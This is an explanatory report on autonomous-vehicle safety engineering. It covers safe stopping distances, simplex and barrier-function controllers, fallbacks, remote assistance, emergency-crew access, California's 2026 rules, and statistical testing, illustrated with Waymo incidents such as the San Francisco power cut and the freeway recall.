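These limits apply to a stationary obstacle. In the shared lane, an oncoming car needs room to stop too. If both drivers see each other at 20 metres and brake equally well, each has only 10 metres, and the limit on a wet road falls from 10.8 to 7.2 metres per second. If the other driver doesn't brake, no speed can guarantee that the cars won't touch, so the robotaxi has to settle who goes first before it enters the lane.

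Software can recalculate the limit many times a second from the measured view. The deceleration is harder to estimate because the car may not be able to measure how slippery the road is until it brakes. A cautious developer would assume a low deceleration whenever the wipers are on.

### A trusted controller behind a learned one

The simplex architecture pairs a learned policy with a simpler controller that engineers can analyse thoroughly. Its inventors wanted to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering them, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

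- a high-performance controller, such as a learned driving policy, with no guarantee of safety;
- a safe controller, which might do no more than hold the lane and brake;
- a decision module that watches the state of the vehicle and chooses between them.

The decision module has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent the accident. By the formula above, a robotaxi moving at 8 metres per second on a wet road needs 12 metres to stop. But if the module checks only ten times a second, the learned policy could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second before the next check. The car would travel 0.8 metres in that time and reach 8.2 metres per second, and would then need another 12.5 metres to stop. So the module has to switch when the free road ahead falls to 13.3 metres.

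*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the simplex architecture because testing and verification before deployment can't rule out a learned system encountering behaviour its designers didn't anticipate. The safe controller only needs to work from any state in which the module might hand over, and engineers can often prove this for a simple controller under stated assumptions about grip and sensor accuracy.

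Those assumptions are the weak point on a street. If the perception software misses a worker, a proof that the safe controller brakes for every listed object doesn't protect her. A second copy of the same network doesn't help much. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies are vulnerable to the same design faults and argues for different algorithms or sensors. A braking controller might therefore use raw lidar distances while the main policy relies on cameras, although spray can still degrade both sensors.

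The safe controller may also have too few manoeuvres. The rule-based planner in the Dash2Sim tests had few collisions but couldn't change lanes. At the lane closure, a controller that only holds its lane and brakes would stop correctly for the paddle but then couldn't clear a path for the ambulance.

### Keeping an escape path open

A slow check, such as a language model's judgement of whether a scene is dangerous, can finish after the best escape route is no longer available. Sinha and colleagues therefore built a planner that calculates several paths at once. One continues the trip, and each of the others ends in a recovery region, a place where the robot can safely remain.

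Even during normal operation, the planner only accepts a next movement that leaves at least one recovery path feasible. It also requires all the recovery paths it keeps open to start with the same commands, for as long as the slow check may take. When the fast monitor raises an alarm, the slow check starts and the robot follows these shared commands until it gets the result, so all of those recovery paths are still possible at that point.

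A car travelling at 10 metres per second might have two options: stopping in its lane or pulling into a gap at the kerb 15 metres ahead. If checking them takes 1.5 seconds and the car keeps its speed, it reaches the gap as the check ends and is going too fast to pull in. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared during the check, it covers 10.5 metres and slows to 4 metres per second. It then needs two metres to stop, so it can still use the gap or stop in its lane.

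Sinha and colleagues compared three planners in 500 simulated drone flights. Their planner always reached the recovery region that the language model had chosen. A planner that kept an escape available but did not account for the model's delay reached it 23% of the time, and one that looked for an escape only after the danger was detected reached it 15% of the time. These figures don't measure whether the language model chose a good region.

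The simulation assumed that the answer would take at most 1.5 seconds, far less than GPT-4's average of 19. A car waiting 19 seconds would have to stop or crawl, since even at 2 metres per second it would travel 38 metres. The mathematical guarantee also requires a known model of the robot's movement, and it requires the recovery regions to stay safe, but a gap at the kerb can fill up while the car waits.

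*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does the slow part of finding recovery regions before an emergency. During normal operation, a VLM marks places in a camera image that fit a general description, such as "empty flat roofs" or "vacant road shoulders". Another model lists what could go wrong in the area, such as heat or injury to workers. The software stores the places and the dangers. When the monitor raises an alarm, the software compares the surroundings with the stored dangers and plans a path that avoids them.

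On a drone, finding the places took 5.8 seconds, and listing the dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. After the alarm, checking for dangers took about 0.01 seconds and planning the path took 1.3 seconds. The check can recognise some dangerous combinations of harmless things. In a room under construction, a walking robot's software had to accept a ladder but avoid a person standing on one. The best version recognised 82% of the unsafe descriptions and 98% of the safe ones, but versions with two other language models recognised only 51% and 59% of the unsafe ones.

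For a car, stored places go out of date quickly. The VLM also sometimes marked places near people or cars, so the later check for dangers is essential. Ganai and colleagues tested only fixed destinations and fixed distances around hazards, and leave merging into moving traffic to future work.

### How a barrier function changes a command

A control barrier function doesn't replace the policy. It corrects individual commands. Engineers define a function h of the robot's position that is positive in free space, zero at the edge of an obstacle and negative inside it. They then require

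dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The robot may approach an obstacle, but the permitted rate shrinks with h and reaches zero at the edge. For each command from the policy, a program finds the closest command that satisfies the condition. Commands that are already safe pass through unchanged.

Suppose h is the distance to a wall in metres and α is 0.75 per second. At one metre from the wall, the robot may approach it at up to 0.75 metres per second, and at 0.4 metres the limit is 0.3 metres per second. If the policy commands 1 metre per second diagonally towards the wall from 0.4 metres away, the filter cuts the speed towards the wall from 0.7 to 0.3 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot slides along the wall instead of hitting it.

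In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models*, Compton, Olkin and colleagues (2026) put such a filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a navigation policy trained in simulation. The filter builds h from lidar readings and needs no object labels. The researchers ran ten trials in each of three settings with the barrier off, then repeated them from the same starting points with it on.

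| Obstacles | Collisions without barrier | Collisions with barrier | Mean time to goal, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid shapes like those in training | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 s, 6.7 s |
| Ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.5 s, 11.0 s |
| Thin tubes hanging at head height | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.5 s, 6.9 s |

The robot reached its goal in every trial. Across the two unfamiliar settings, it had six collisions in 20 trials without the barrier and none in 20 with it, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But with only 20 trials, the true collision rate with the barrier could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

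The result supports a useful principle for streets, that a geometric check can protect a robot from objects its policy never trained on, but the numbers don't carry over. The robot walked forward at no more than 1 metre per second among stationary obstacles, and the filter assumed it could change its velocity instantly. With h equal to distance, following the limit up to an obstacle requires a deceleration of α times the speed. That is 0.75 metres per second squared at 1 metre per second but 7.5 at 10 metres per second, nearly twice what the wet road in the earlier example allows. A car's barrier function therefore has to include its speed, its braking ability and the movements of everyone else.

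Lidar also has trouble with glass. In one of their longer runs, Compton and colleagues covered a glass door and window with cardboard because the robot might otherwise have tried to walk through the glass. Geometry can't show what a signal means, either. If the shared lane were empty but the paddle showed STOP, a barrier function based on obstacles would let the robotaxi drive in.

### Stopping, pulling over or creeping forward

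At the lane closure, the robotaxi is already stationary, so a "stop when unsure" rule would keep it where it is. That is the right starting point because staying there follows the worker's last order and keeps the car away from oncoming traffic. If the ambulance has room to pass the queue and use the shared lane, staying still may not delay it. When oncoming cars are already in that lane, the ambulance has to wait for them whatever the robotaxi does. Staying still becomes harmful when the ambulance has no room to pass and the robotaxi keeps waiting after the worker has released it.

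Pulling over helps if there is a clear space at the kerb before the first cone. The car has to confirm with its side sensors that the space is long enough and free of obstacles and workers. Beyond the first cone, pulling over would take the car into the work area, where people may have their backs to traffic and the road surface may be missing.

The car might open a gap for the ambulance at little risk by creeping forward a metre or two within its own lane, stopping short of the worker. If it creeps into the shared lane against the paddle, however, it could come face to face with an oncoming driver, and its low speed would keep it there longer.

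Once the worker has released the car and the lane is clear, creeping is too cautious. If the closure is 100 metres long, a car holds up the ambulance behind it for 50 seconds at 2 metres per second, but only 20 seconds at 5 metres per second. A careful driver would probably choose about the higher speed. The slower car would then fail the test suggested earlier, which allows ten seconds more than such a driver takes.

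The robotaxi can't back out because there is a queue behind it. It should stay where it is, using any free space between it and the worker to make room, and ask for remote assistance early. Once it has permission, it should drive through at a speed that suits how much it can see.

### When to resume

Leaving a fallback can be as risky as entering one. According to Kröger and Brettin, the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles allow a vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard on these manoeuvres, always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes driving. Neither gives detailed instructions for getting back into traffic. Kröger and Brettin point out that other drivers may have adjusted to the stationary car and can be confused if it suddenly moves.

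Cars also use milder fallbacks, such as slowing down or switching planners. Requiring a person to approve every return from these to normal driving would be impractical, but a car that returns automatically can switch back and forth too rapidly. Suppose a monitor checks a strange scene ten times a second, and each check has an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm. A car that enters the fallback at each alarm and leaves it at the next clear check would enter it about once every 1.1 seconds, alternately braking and accelerating in a way that drivers behind would have trouble predicting.

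To prevent this, engineers can require a period without alarms before the car returns to normal. With three clear seconds, or 30 checks in a row, the car in the example would enter the fallback about once every 24 seconds. Engineers can also set a stricter limit for leaving the fallback than for entering it, a technique called hysteresis. The simplex controller above takes over when the free road falls to 13.3 metres, and it might hand back control only when the free road exceeds 20 metres. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) gives the general condition that the system must be both safe and stable before the controller hands back control.

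Lastly, they can limit how many times a car tries to return to normal driving. If it has done so twice in the same street and entered the fallback again each time, the cause is evidently still there, and a third attempt needs a person's approval. Without this limit, a car could block a fire engine for half an hour while repeating the same failed manoeuvre.

The condition for resuming should match the reason for stopping. If the car stopped for fog, it can resume once visibility improves. After an unexplained collision, it needs confirmation that nobody is underneath or close by. If it stopped for the worker's paddle, it should not resume just because its monitor raises no alert, since the worker's stored order still applies.

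## Getting help from remote staff and emergency crews

The robotaxi at the worker's paddle, with an ambulance behind it, may need a decision that its software can't make. The company's remote staff can make that decision, or a police officer or firefighter at the scene can take over. Both kinds of help are limited and take time.

### From the car's request to an answer

Waymo's remote staff don't watch its cars continuously. They respond when a car's software sends a specific request, and the software can use or reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). At the lane closure, an exchange could go like this:

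1. The car stays where it is and sends its position, its status, camera images and a question, such as whether the worker has released its lane.
2. A remote assistant studies the images and answers. The assistant may also suggest a path or give the car a new goal, but doesn't steer.
3. The car compares the answer with its current sensor data. If the assistant took eight seconds and the worker has turned the paddle back to STOP, the answer is out of date and the car should discard it.
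4. If the answer passes this check, the car plans the path and drives it, still braking for anything in the way.
5. If nobody answers within a set time, or the connection drops, the car uses a fallback that needs no outside help. Here that means staying behind the paddle.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US developers about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, summarises their answers. Several said their cars often pull over to reach a minimal risk condition if remote staff don't respond in time. All seven said their software would ignore dangerous advice.

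The January school-bus case in Austin, in which a Waymo acted on a wrong "No" from remote staff, casts doubt on that assurance, as Markey's office points out. A car sends a request because its own evidence is weak, so it often has little to set against a wrong answer. Suppose it puts the chance that the bus's signals are on at 70%, and remote staff answer correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still

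(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 4.5%,

or one in 22. A second, independent "No" would reduce it to about one in 1,000. Two people looking at the same blurred image may make the same mistake, so the second should get a new image. A developer could reserve second opinions for answers that would let the car do something dangerous.

The exchange also depends on the car sending a request. If the car hasn't sent one after standing in a traffic lane for a minute with no red light or queue ahead, the company's computers could open one automatically.

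### Remote assistance and remote driving

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| The person's task | Answer a question, suggest a path or change the goal | Steer, brake or accelerate in real time |
| Effect of delay | The answer may be out of date, so the car has to check it | Every correction comes late |
| Lost signal | The car carries on or stops by itself | The car has to take over at once |
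| Who is driving | The automated driving system | The remote person |

Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. Remote driving involves a delay in each direction, because the image has to reach the person and the command has to return. At 250 milliseconds each way, a car would travel 6.7 metres at 30 mph before a command could take effect, or 2.2 metres at 10 mph, not counting the person's reaction time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, which allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, gave no figures for delay.

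Average delays also leave out the worst cases. May Mobility reported a normal one-way delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500. A remotely driven car therefore needs a fallback that works without the remote driver when the signal fails.

When a stopped car requests help, a quarter-second delay matters much less than the time a person takes to understand the scene. Markey's office raises a stronger concern when it asks whether staff know local traffic law. Half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. But the person who misjudged the Austin school bus was in Michigan, so a rule against overseas staff would not have prevented that mistake.

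Waymo says its staff never steer its cars. Only its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and contact with emergency crews, can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Responsibility is less clearly divided than the table suggests. Investigators can ask what the driver did in a case of remote driving, but for remote assistance they have to examine the question, the images, the answer and the car's check of the answer, any of which may have been at fault. The company is responsible for designing all four.

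### Why demand peaks when help is scarce

The average number of busy staff equals the number of requests per minute times the average request length in minutes. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars whose requests last two minutes each, the average number of busy staff would be twice the number of requests the fleet makes per minute.

| Each car sends a request every | Requests a minute | Staff busy |
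|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6.7 | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 27 | 53 |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 160 |

Thirteen is an average, so the company needs more staff than that even on a quiet day. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, then with 14 staff, four in five cars would have to wait, and the average wait would be 2.4 minutes. With 20 staff, only about 6% of cars would have to wait, and the average wait would be about one second.

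If a citywide event makes each car need help every ten minutes, 80 requests a minute arrive at first, but these 20 people can complete only ten. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new requests. After about half an hour, 80 cars are driving, 20 are getting help and 700 are waiting, for an average of 70 minutes each. Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave 600 cars waiting for half an hour.

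Twenty people for 800 cars is close to Waymo's real ratio. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If every request took two minutes and nobody had a break, the staff could answer one request per car every 86 minutes. Waymo's requests are probably shorter. *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* quotes a company letter saying they "typically last only seconds". But all seven developers refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how much spare capacity the staff have.

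Hiring 140 more people for a few bad days a year would be expensive. A developer can do more by removing the cause of most requests.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

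Waymo had added the confirmations early in its deployment as a precaution, and says they worked in smaller outages. One car waiting for confirmation at an intersection with its traffic lights out is a minor nuisance, but when every car took this precaution at once, they blocked streets. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

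The Voice of San Francisco reported that data Waymo filed with the state's Public Utilities Commission shows 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the outage. One car can stop several times, so accounts that give this as the number of cars may overstate it. Gridlocked traffic may also have caused a few of the stops.

According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's report on a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026, somebody had to retrieve a car manually in at least 63 cases, and first responders removed at least two of those cars. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters found streets blocked on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

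San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, Mary Ellen Carroll of the Department of Emergency Management said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo took its cars off the roads after Mayor Daniel Lurie finally called its chief executive and asked for their immediate removal, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

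At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. That suggests the cars and the emergency crews were competing for some of the same staff. Answering the crews first would have delayed the cars very little. If 20 people are each handling two-minute requests, one becomes free every six seconds on average, so a call moved to the front of the queue gets a quick answer even with 700 cars waiting. If only five specialists can take these calls, one becomes free every 24 seconds on average, and some callers will wait more than half a minute.

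Waymo told the supervisors that it had since adopted a form of triage, given its hotline staff more training and adjusted its driving software. It declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of remote staff to cars was, or when it would add capacity.

Waymo's software change gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". The cars then need fewer confirmations from remote staff, but those confirmations were there to catch mistakes, so Waymo also needs to check that mistakes don't increase. The change would do little after an earthquake, when cars might send requests for help with rubble, closed bridges and evacuation routes, possibly over a damaged mobile network. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues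 that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

### When emergency crews have to move the car

Early on Sunday, 1 March 2026, a Waymo car was picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance on its way to the victims, which had to find another route. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) uses a bystander's video to reconstruct what happened next. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo. About 30 seconds later, he could get in. While in contact with Waymo's staff, he took nearly another minute to switch off the driving system and drive the car into a parking garage.

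Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. Christa Stedman, a spokesperson for the ambulance service, confirmed in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) that the car had briefly obstructed one ambulance, but said there was no significant effect on patient care. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports still called blocking an ambulance "an unacceptable operational failure". Stedman and Lohr can both be right, because the service had another route that night but a crew on a narrower street might not.

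Based on the timings, an instant answer from the hotline could have saved little time, at most about half a minute. Most of the remaining time went on getting the car out of its automated mode and driving it away. The procedure would have taken longer without an officer nearby.

TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo and move it out of traffic during an emergency. In one, a Waymo couldn't turn around when the highway patrol was sending traffic back from a fire near Redwood City. A Waymo employee asked officers to drive the car away and arrange transport for its passenger, although the company has its own roadside team. At least two of the six were at active crime scenes, according to TechCrunch's *Who’s driving Waymo’s self-driving cars?*.

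The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that San Antonio's police and fire departments have instructions for dealing with an unresponsive driverless car, contacting its operator and directing cars away from a scene, while Dallas is still working out its procedures. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders, and this training takes up emergency workers' time.

### California's 2026 rules

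California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The official text is in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. From 1 July 2026, companies applying to deploy driverless vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds must certify that:

- staff who know the car's situation answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, whenever the car is on a public road;
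- an emergency official near the car can reach such staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device;
- staff can immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

Officials may also send an "emergency geofencing message", an electronic order that marks an area on a map. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

The company has two minutes to send its instruction, but the area doesn't have to be empty by then, so a company could meet the deadline while its car is still in front of a fire engine. An earlier draft would have prohibited driverless vehicles from operating inside the area. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency changed the wording after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the state law behind the rules.

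The rules also replace an older type of report with one that developers must file for each "immobilization", stating how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines an immobilization as a case where a car can't continue and someone has to retrieve or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes until a remote assistant answers, then drives off by itself, doesn't count. During the power cut, the definition would probably have covered the 63 retrievals but not most of the other stops.

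The DMV can now enforce its rules by reducing a company's fleet, service area or operating hours, or by requiring a person in the car. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

### One order, from dispatcher to car

Suppose a gas main breaks at six in the evening and a fire captain wants every robotaxi out of the surrounding four blocks.

| Step | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The city arranges to send messages | A company has up to 30 business days to set this up after the city's request |
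| The captain asks a dispatcher to mark the area | The crew is busy with the leak, or the marked area leaves out a street that fire engines need |
| The company receives the order | The message goes astray, or staff have to re-enter it by hand |
| The company instructs its fleet | It meets the two-minute limit, but a car has already entered |
| The car receives the instruction | The mobile network is overloaded, or the car has no signal |
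| The car leaves | A hose, a queue or a police car blocks the way out |
| The order ends | It expires while crews are still working, and cars return |

A car at 25 mph covers about 1,340 metres in two minutes, so a car more than a kilometre away when the company receives the captain's order can be inside the area before the company has to send any instruction. Developers should aim to pass the order on within seconds, which is feasible if software does it without waiting for a person.

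Getting cars out is harder than keeping them away. A car that stopped because it couldn't handle the scene still can't handle it after being ordered to leave. If it tries to leave, it may drive over a hose or towards people who are evacuating. It should leave only by a route it can check with its sensors, and otherwise stay put and alert remote staff. A company could test the whole process with an unannounced drill, measuring the time from the captain's request until the last car has left.

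These orders don't help at the lane closure, because a dispatcher won't mark an area for every ambulance that has to pass roadworks. The car has to handle that encounter with its own software or with help from remote staff or the worker.

### Notice of parades and road works

Cities know about many disruptions in advance, because parades have published routes, street markets have regular hours, and road crews usually work under dated permits. California's rules require developers to have a process for keeping their maps up to date, using reliable public information where appropriate. A developer that receives notice of a disruption can close streets to its cars, move pick-up points and put more remote staff on duty. Notice of the Denver farmers' market might have kept the Waymo out even after someone had moved the barricades.

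A roadworks notice describes a plan, and the actual work may differ from it. A crew may start late, finish early or extend its cones into the next block because a lorry needs to unload. The permit won't show which direction of traffic currently faces the STOP paddle. Cars should therefore treat a notice as a reason to expect a closure. They shouldn't treat a missing notice as evidence that a street is open, or a planned finishing time as evidence that the workers have gone.

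The gridlock after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, which caught many robotaxis in one neighbourhood, shows another limit of restricted areas. The date is known in advance, and a city can announce which streets it will close for a display. But when the display ends, the crowd leaves all at once, mostly through streets that stayed open. A useful restricted area would have to cover the crowd's likely routes home and last until they had cleared. That would deny rides to many people who want them, and it could move the jam to the edge of the area, where those people would go to meet their cars.

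### The company's job or the city's

Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, argues that people should treat cooperation between humans and automated vehicles as normal. Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator* quotes experts interviewed by WIRED, who regard remote staff as an important backstop because automated cars will keep encountering new situations indefinitely. A company that removed this help to make its cars look more independent would make them less safe.

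Markey is concerned that secrecy keeps the public from knowing how much the cars depend on people. Publishing how often cars request help would help, but that rate alone could mislead, because a developer can lower it by programming cars to request help in fewer situations. Companies should also publish waiting times and the share of wrong answers.

The other complaint is that public crews end up doing the company's work. Futurism reported that supervisor Alan Wong said at the March hearing that first responders "should not be AAA roadside assistance". Waymo's representatives agreed with the city that first responders were being relied on too much to remove disabled cars.

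This complaint has more force against driverless cars than against badly parked human drivers, because an officer can usually get a human driver to move by shouting or waving. In Austin, near a mass shooting, the officer had to scan a code, contact the company, get into the car and drive it himself. Some help from emergency crews is unavoidable, because a company can't have an employee within a minute of every street, and a car blocking an ambulance has to move at once. But the developer should treat each case as a failure to diagnose and fix, even if the crew followed its training. Cities could also charge companies for the crews' time, as many already do for repeated false burglar alarms. Companies would then have a financial reason to send their own crews sooner.

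## Testing performance and checking that a repair holds

After tracing a failure and changing the software, a developer has to test whether the change works, both in the original scene and in slightly different ones. The obvious first step is to rerun the recorded failure. The developer then has to choose which variations to test, because there are too many to run them all, and decide how much passing those tests proves.

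### Choosing which combinations to run

Six of the things that can vary at the lane closure are the rain, the ambulance, the worker's order, the number of other oncoming cars, the light, and the free space at the kerb. If each has three settings, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and a test-track crew that stages ten a day would need 73 days to run them all.

Testers often settle for pairwise testing, in which every setting of each factor occurs at least once with every setting of each other factor. The six factors form 15 pairs with nine combinations of settings each, or 135 in all. A single run covers 15 of these at once, so a small set is enough. This one has 13 runs:

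| Run | Rain | Ambulance | Worker's order | Other oncoming cars | Light | Kerb space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Behind | STOP | 1 | Dusk | Long |
| 2 | Heavy | None | STOP | 1 | Dusk | Short |
| 3 | Light | Oncoming | SLOW | 1 | Dusk | Short |
| 4 | Light | Behind | STOP, then hidden | 0 | Dusk | Short |
| 5 | Light | Behind | STOP | 4 | Day | Short |
| 6 | Light | Behind | STOP | 1 | Night | None |
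| 7 | None | Oncoming | STOP, then hidden | 4 | Night | Short |
| 8 | Light | None | STOP, then hidden | 4 | Night | Long |
| 9 | Heavy | Behind | SLOW | 4 | Night | Long |
| 10 | Heavy | Oncoming | STOP | 0 | Night | Long |
| 11 | Heavy | Oncoming | STOP, then hidden | 1 | Day | Long |
| 12 | Heavy | Oncoming | STOP, then hidden | 4 | Dusk | None |
| 13 | None | None | SLOW | 0 | Day | None |

Now suppose that once something hides the worker, heavy rain lowers the software's confidence in a STOP order, but not enough to stop the car from waiting. If an ambulance is also behind the car, the car drives off. Run 9 has heavy rain with an ambulance behind, run 4 has an ambulance behind with a hidden order, and runs 11 and 12 have heavy rain with a hidden order. No run has all three, so the car passes every run despite the fault.

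No set of thirteen runs can cover every combination of three settings. Six factors with three settings each have 540 such combinations, and each run covers 20, so thirteen runs cover at most 260. Covering all 540 takes at least 27 runs. Mathematicians have found sets of 33 that do it, but even those can still miss a fault that needs four settings together.

A sensible compromise is to test every pair of factor settings, and to test larger combinations where engineers find a reason to in a log. If they suspect that rain, ambulances and hidden orders interact, they can run all 27 combinations of those three factors while varying the other three. When a run fails, they can change one factor at a time to find the smallest combination that still causes the failure. They should also vary the timing within each run, because "ambulance behind" covers many moments of arrival. For example, the car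 may fail only when the siren starts within two seconds of the worker disappearing from view.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the repaired car then handles 300 real closures without a failure. If its true failure rate per encounter is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 encounters, this chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

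If a robot handles 300 encounters without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1% per encounter. The rate may be far lower, but 300 encounters are too few to show that. For n encounters without a failure, this upper bound is about 3/n.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the scene occurs. The last column uses the made-up fleet from the earlier example, in which 4,000 cars encounter 12,000 work zones a day.

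| Clean encounters | 95% upper bound per encounter | Failures the fleet could still have |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,140 a day |
| 300 | 0.99% | 119 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 12 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | One every 83 days |

All these figures require independent encounters, which is where many impressive totals fall apart. If a simulator gives the same result every time it runs a scene, 300 runs of that scene contain one piece of evidence. Small random changes help less than one might expect. Suppose a team runs ten closures 30 times each, with slightly different traffic. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs at the same closure, the 300 runs are worth about

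300 / (1 + 29ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5 that is only 19, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 14%.

The same thing happens on real roads. When 200 robotaxis with the same software pass one closed ramp on one night, they all meet the same signs and cones, so their 200 successes are closer to one test than to 200 independent tests.

The encounters also have to be comparable. Results from closures on dry suburban streets don't establish how the robot will perform on a wet freeway at night, and the count has to restart after any software release that changes the relevant behaviour. The company also has to detect the failures. If its logs flag only half of them, 300 encounters with no recorded failures put the upper bound on the failure rate at 2%.

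Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A car that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 300 encounters without a failure. If a developer tests ten builds with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Engineers who repair each failure and rerun the same 300 scenes weaken the evidence further, because they have in effect fitted the software to the test. They should reserve some scenes for the final test and use them only once.

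### Freeway closures in the spring of 2026

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes is the best public example of a repair that needed such scrutiny. Waymo launched freeway rides in November 2025 (Parks, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. According to NHTSA's recall report 26E035, the cars did not recognise the signs, although the road authorities had planned the closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures.

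On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 13 cases. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that his car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it.

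The recall report attributes the Phoenix entries to a failure of recognition, but leaves open whether the Bay Area entries resulted from a failure of recognition, ranking or both. The two groups of entries may therefore have needed different repairs. Even if the measures that followed the Phoenix entries worked perfectly for planned closures, they might have done nothing for a car that detects cones but ranks a truck beside it as the greater danger.

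Waymo's safety board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo promised improvements without details in the version of the report that NHTSA dates to 17 June, and described them in the amended version of 2 July. The last column below lists a suggested test for each improvement.

| Change | What it addresses | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Classification | Closures with missing signs or widely spaced cones |
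| More appropriate priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards | Ranking | A line of cones with a fast truck in the next lane |
| Lower speed when the car may be in a zone | Doubt about the classification | A closure that workers have half taken down |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a zone | Recognition or ranking of police and other crews | A patrol car signalling from among the cones |
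| Better identification of planned closures | Advance information | A crew that starts an hour early |
| More use of remote assistance after an entry | Fallback | Several cars entering at the same time |

These changes are fairly thorough, since they cover both stated causes and what happens if the car gets in anyway. But the report contains no test results, so outsiders can't tell how much any of the changes helped.

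Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July, but the recall report is the better source. Waymo had only nine days between the first installation and the return to collect evidence on the road, so it presumably relied on earlier tests, in simulation or with a person at the wheel.

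NHTSA's follow-up wouldn't have quickly shown whether the remedy worked. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA reminded Waymo that it owed eight quarterly status reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy, not how well it works. Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates it over the air, so that number reached 100% within two weeks.

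### Eleven more entries in the autumn

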